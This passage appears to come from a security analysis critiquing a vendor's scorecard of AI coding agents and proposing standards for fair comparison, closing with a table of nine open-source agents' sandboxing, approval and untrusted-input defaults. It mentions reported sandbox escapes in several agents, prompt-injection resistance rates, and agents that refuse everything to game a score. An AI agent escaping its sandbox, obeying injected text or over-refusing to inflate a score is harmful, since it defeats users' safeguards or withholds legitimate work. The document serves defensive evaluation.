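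### grith's scorecard of seven agents

Comparison tables avoid some of the problems with vulnerability counts because they cover protections instead of failures. grith's *We Audited the Security of 7 Open-Source AI Agents* rates the sandboxes, permissions and handling of untrusted input in OpenClaw, Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Cline, Aider and Open Interpreter, which runs model-written code on the user's machine. grith is developing a security proxy for coding agents and recommends it at the end of the article.

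The scorecard is undated but cites events from February 2026. Despite the word "audited", grith describes consulting advisories, vendors' documentation and other researchers' work, and reports no tests of its own. Two of the seven agents, Claude Code and Cursor, aren't open source. Several entries no longer describe the current products:

| Tool | grith's entry | Later state |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | No sandbox | Sandbox on by default on supported systems |
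| Claude Code | No sandbox except optional Docker; a coarse list of allowed commands | Optional Seatbelt or Bubblewrap sandbox; a classifier reviews most actions by default |
| Codex | seccomp and Landlock on Linux | Bubblewrap and seccomp, with Landlock as a fallback |

The Cursor entry is the most misleading for someone choosing a tool today. Cursor's release notes for version 2.0, *New Coding Model and Agent Interface*, say that agent commands on macOS run by default in a sandbox that blocks internet access and limits writes to the workspace. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, describes how Cursor extended this to Linux and Windows. The sandbox requires a recent kernel on Linux and WSL2 on Windows.

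The Claude Code entry was probably incomplete when grith wrote it, because Anthropic had released its sandbox package in October 2025. The scorecard is more accurate about Aider, which still has no sandbox and relies on the user to read each prompt. It also lists no published CVEs for Aider, so a developer who chose an agent by its CVE record would prefer one of the least protected tools in the table.

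grith's main conclusion is that "only one agent (Codex) has OS-level sandboxing". That depends on which agents it chose and on ignoring optional sandboxes. It included OpenClaw and Open Interpreter, neither of which has a sandbox by default, but left out Gemini CLI, which has several optional ones, and OpenHands, whose web interface uses Docker by default. Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, is another omission. Its agent's terminal now runs in a sandbox by default, without network access or permission to write to `.git`.

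Ashkenazi and Tsukerman's talk contradicts the conclusion more directly. They reported sandbox escapes in Codex, Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, three of which are in grith's table.

A small selection of tools can also mislead researchers who have no product to sell. In the April edition of their source-code study, Barbaste and colleagues concluded that sandboxing was linked to size, because the two largest harnesses, Codex and Gemini CLI, both had sandboxes. They withdrew that explanation after adding OpenCode and Hermes to the study.

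grith also judges the agents by whether they evaluate each system call, which is what its own product does, and concludes that none of them do. This is too sweeping. Codex's seccomp filter on Linux checks system calls, and its Seatbelt profile on macOS checks each attempt to write a file. grith's proxy is meant to go further by tracking whether data from a sensitive file is about to leave over the network, for example. That could help when a sandbox allows both the reading and the connection, but the article gives no test results for the proxy.

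Such ratings often rely on vendors' descriptions, which weakens them. Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, another rating by a security company, found public evidence for only 17% of the defences it credited to agents. Open-source tools should do better by this measure because anyone can check the code for a described protection.

### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison needs to name the exact version of each tool tested. Barbaste and colleagues studied Gemini CLI 0.50.0 in July, and Li tested 0.70.0 in November. When announcements conflict with the code, checking the code of a specific version also shows what the tool contains. Enyioha's article mentions a sandbox built into OpenCode, but Barbaste and colleagues found no operating-system isolation in the version they read.

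A comparison also has to specify which settings were on. The fairest approach is to test each tool as installed and again with its strongest documented protections, and to report the two results separately. A single table entry can't show both. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026), an academic comparison, marks Gemini CLI's sandbox as "Possible" without noting that it is off by default. Actual use can also differ from the default. When Betts and colleagues described Cursor's sandbox, a third of requests on supported platforms were using it.

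A fair comparison tests the tools on the same tasks and attacks with the same model. Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, tested OpenClaw on 47 harmful scenarios with six models. Without their own extra defences, it resisted between 17% and 83% of the scenarios, depending on the model. A comparison that ran one tool with the weakest of those models and another with the strongest could therefore rank the less secure harness higher.

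A model's behavior is easily mistaken for the harness's. The academic comparison, for example, credits Cline with detecting injection patterns, partly because of a written warning that began "I need to address an important security concern". That warning could simply be the model's reply, in which case Cline might not give the same protection with another model.

Every set of attacks needs harmless controls, because otherwise an agent that refuses everything would get a perfect score. Controls can also confirm that the protection under test is working. Li ran 28 controls for each model, including harmless commands that should run and forbidden ones that should fail, and all had the expected result.

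Finally, security results need to be accompanied by a measure of how often agents interrupt users, because of approval fatigue, where users asked too often start approving requests without checking them. Betts and colleagues report that Cursor's sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, but they don't say how many times either group stopped or whether the two groups did similar work. It would be more useful to report the number of approval prompts per completed task, and how many of those prompts were for actions that a careful user would have refused.

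Even if a comparison met all these conditions, no single ranking would suit every user. Barbaste and colleagues consider Aider's minimal protection defensible in a developer tool with trusted users, but say it limits Aider's use in companies and automated deployments. Someone who reviews strangers' pull requests has more reason to care about isolation and headless behaviour than about how precise the allow rules are.

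### Nine open-source tools in November 2026

The table below summarises the defaults of nine tools, based on documentation, source code and tests available between July and November 2026. It leaves out Roo Code and Continue because their makers have stopped developing them. "Unknown" means the evidence is inconclusive, not that the tool lacks a protection.

| Tool | Isolation by default | Routine shell commands by default | Treatment of untrusted text | Headless behaviour |
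|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | Operating-system sandbox with network off | Run inside the sandbox | Skips an untrusted project's settings; the network block limits leaks | Read-only sandbox; blocked actions fail |
| Gemini CLI | None; Seatbelt, containers or Windows integrity levels available | Wait for the user | Loads a project's context files only if the user trusts the folder | Ignores project settings unless the workflow marks the folder as trusted; `--yolo` runs what the allowlist permits |
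| OpenCode | None | Run | Unknown | Sources disagree on whether actions that need approval fail or run |
| Cline | None | Wait for the user in Act mode | Unknown | Runs commands in Act mode |
| OpenHands | Docker for the web interface; none for the terminal version | Depend on the confirmation policy | Marks repository text as untrusted for the model | Unknown |
| Aider | None | Wait for a yes or no | Unknown | Unknown |
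| Mistral Vibe | None | Wait for the user unless the command is on the allowed list | Unknown | Unknown |
| Pi | None; containers and virtual machines available | Run | Holds back project settings and extensions until the user trusts the folder, but loads context files | Unknown |
| Hermes | None; Docker, SSH and cloud services available | Go through a check for dangerous commands | Scans context files and blocks suspicious ones | Unknown |
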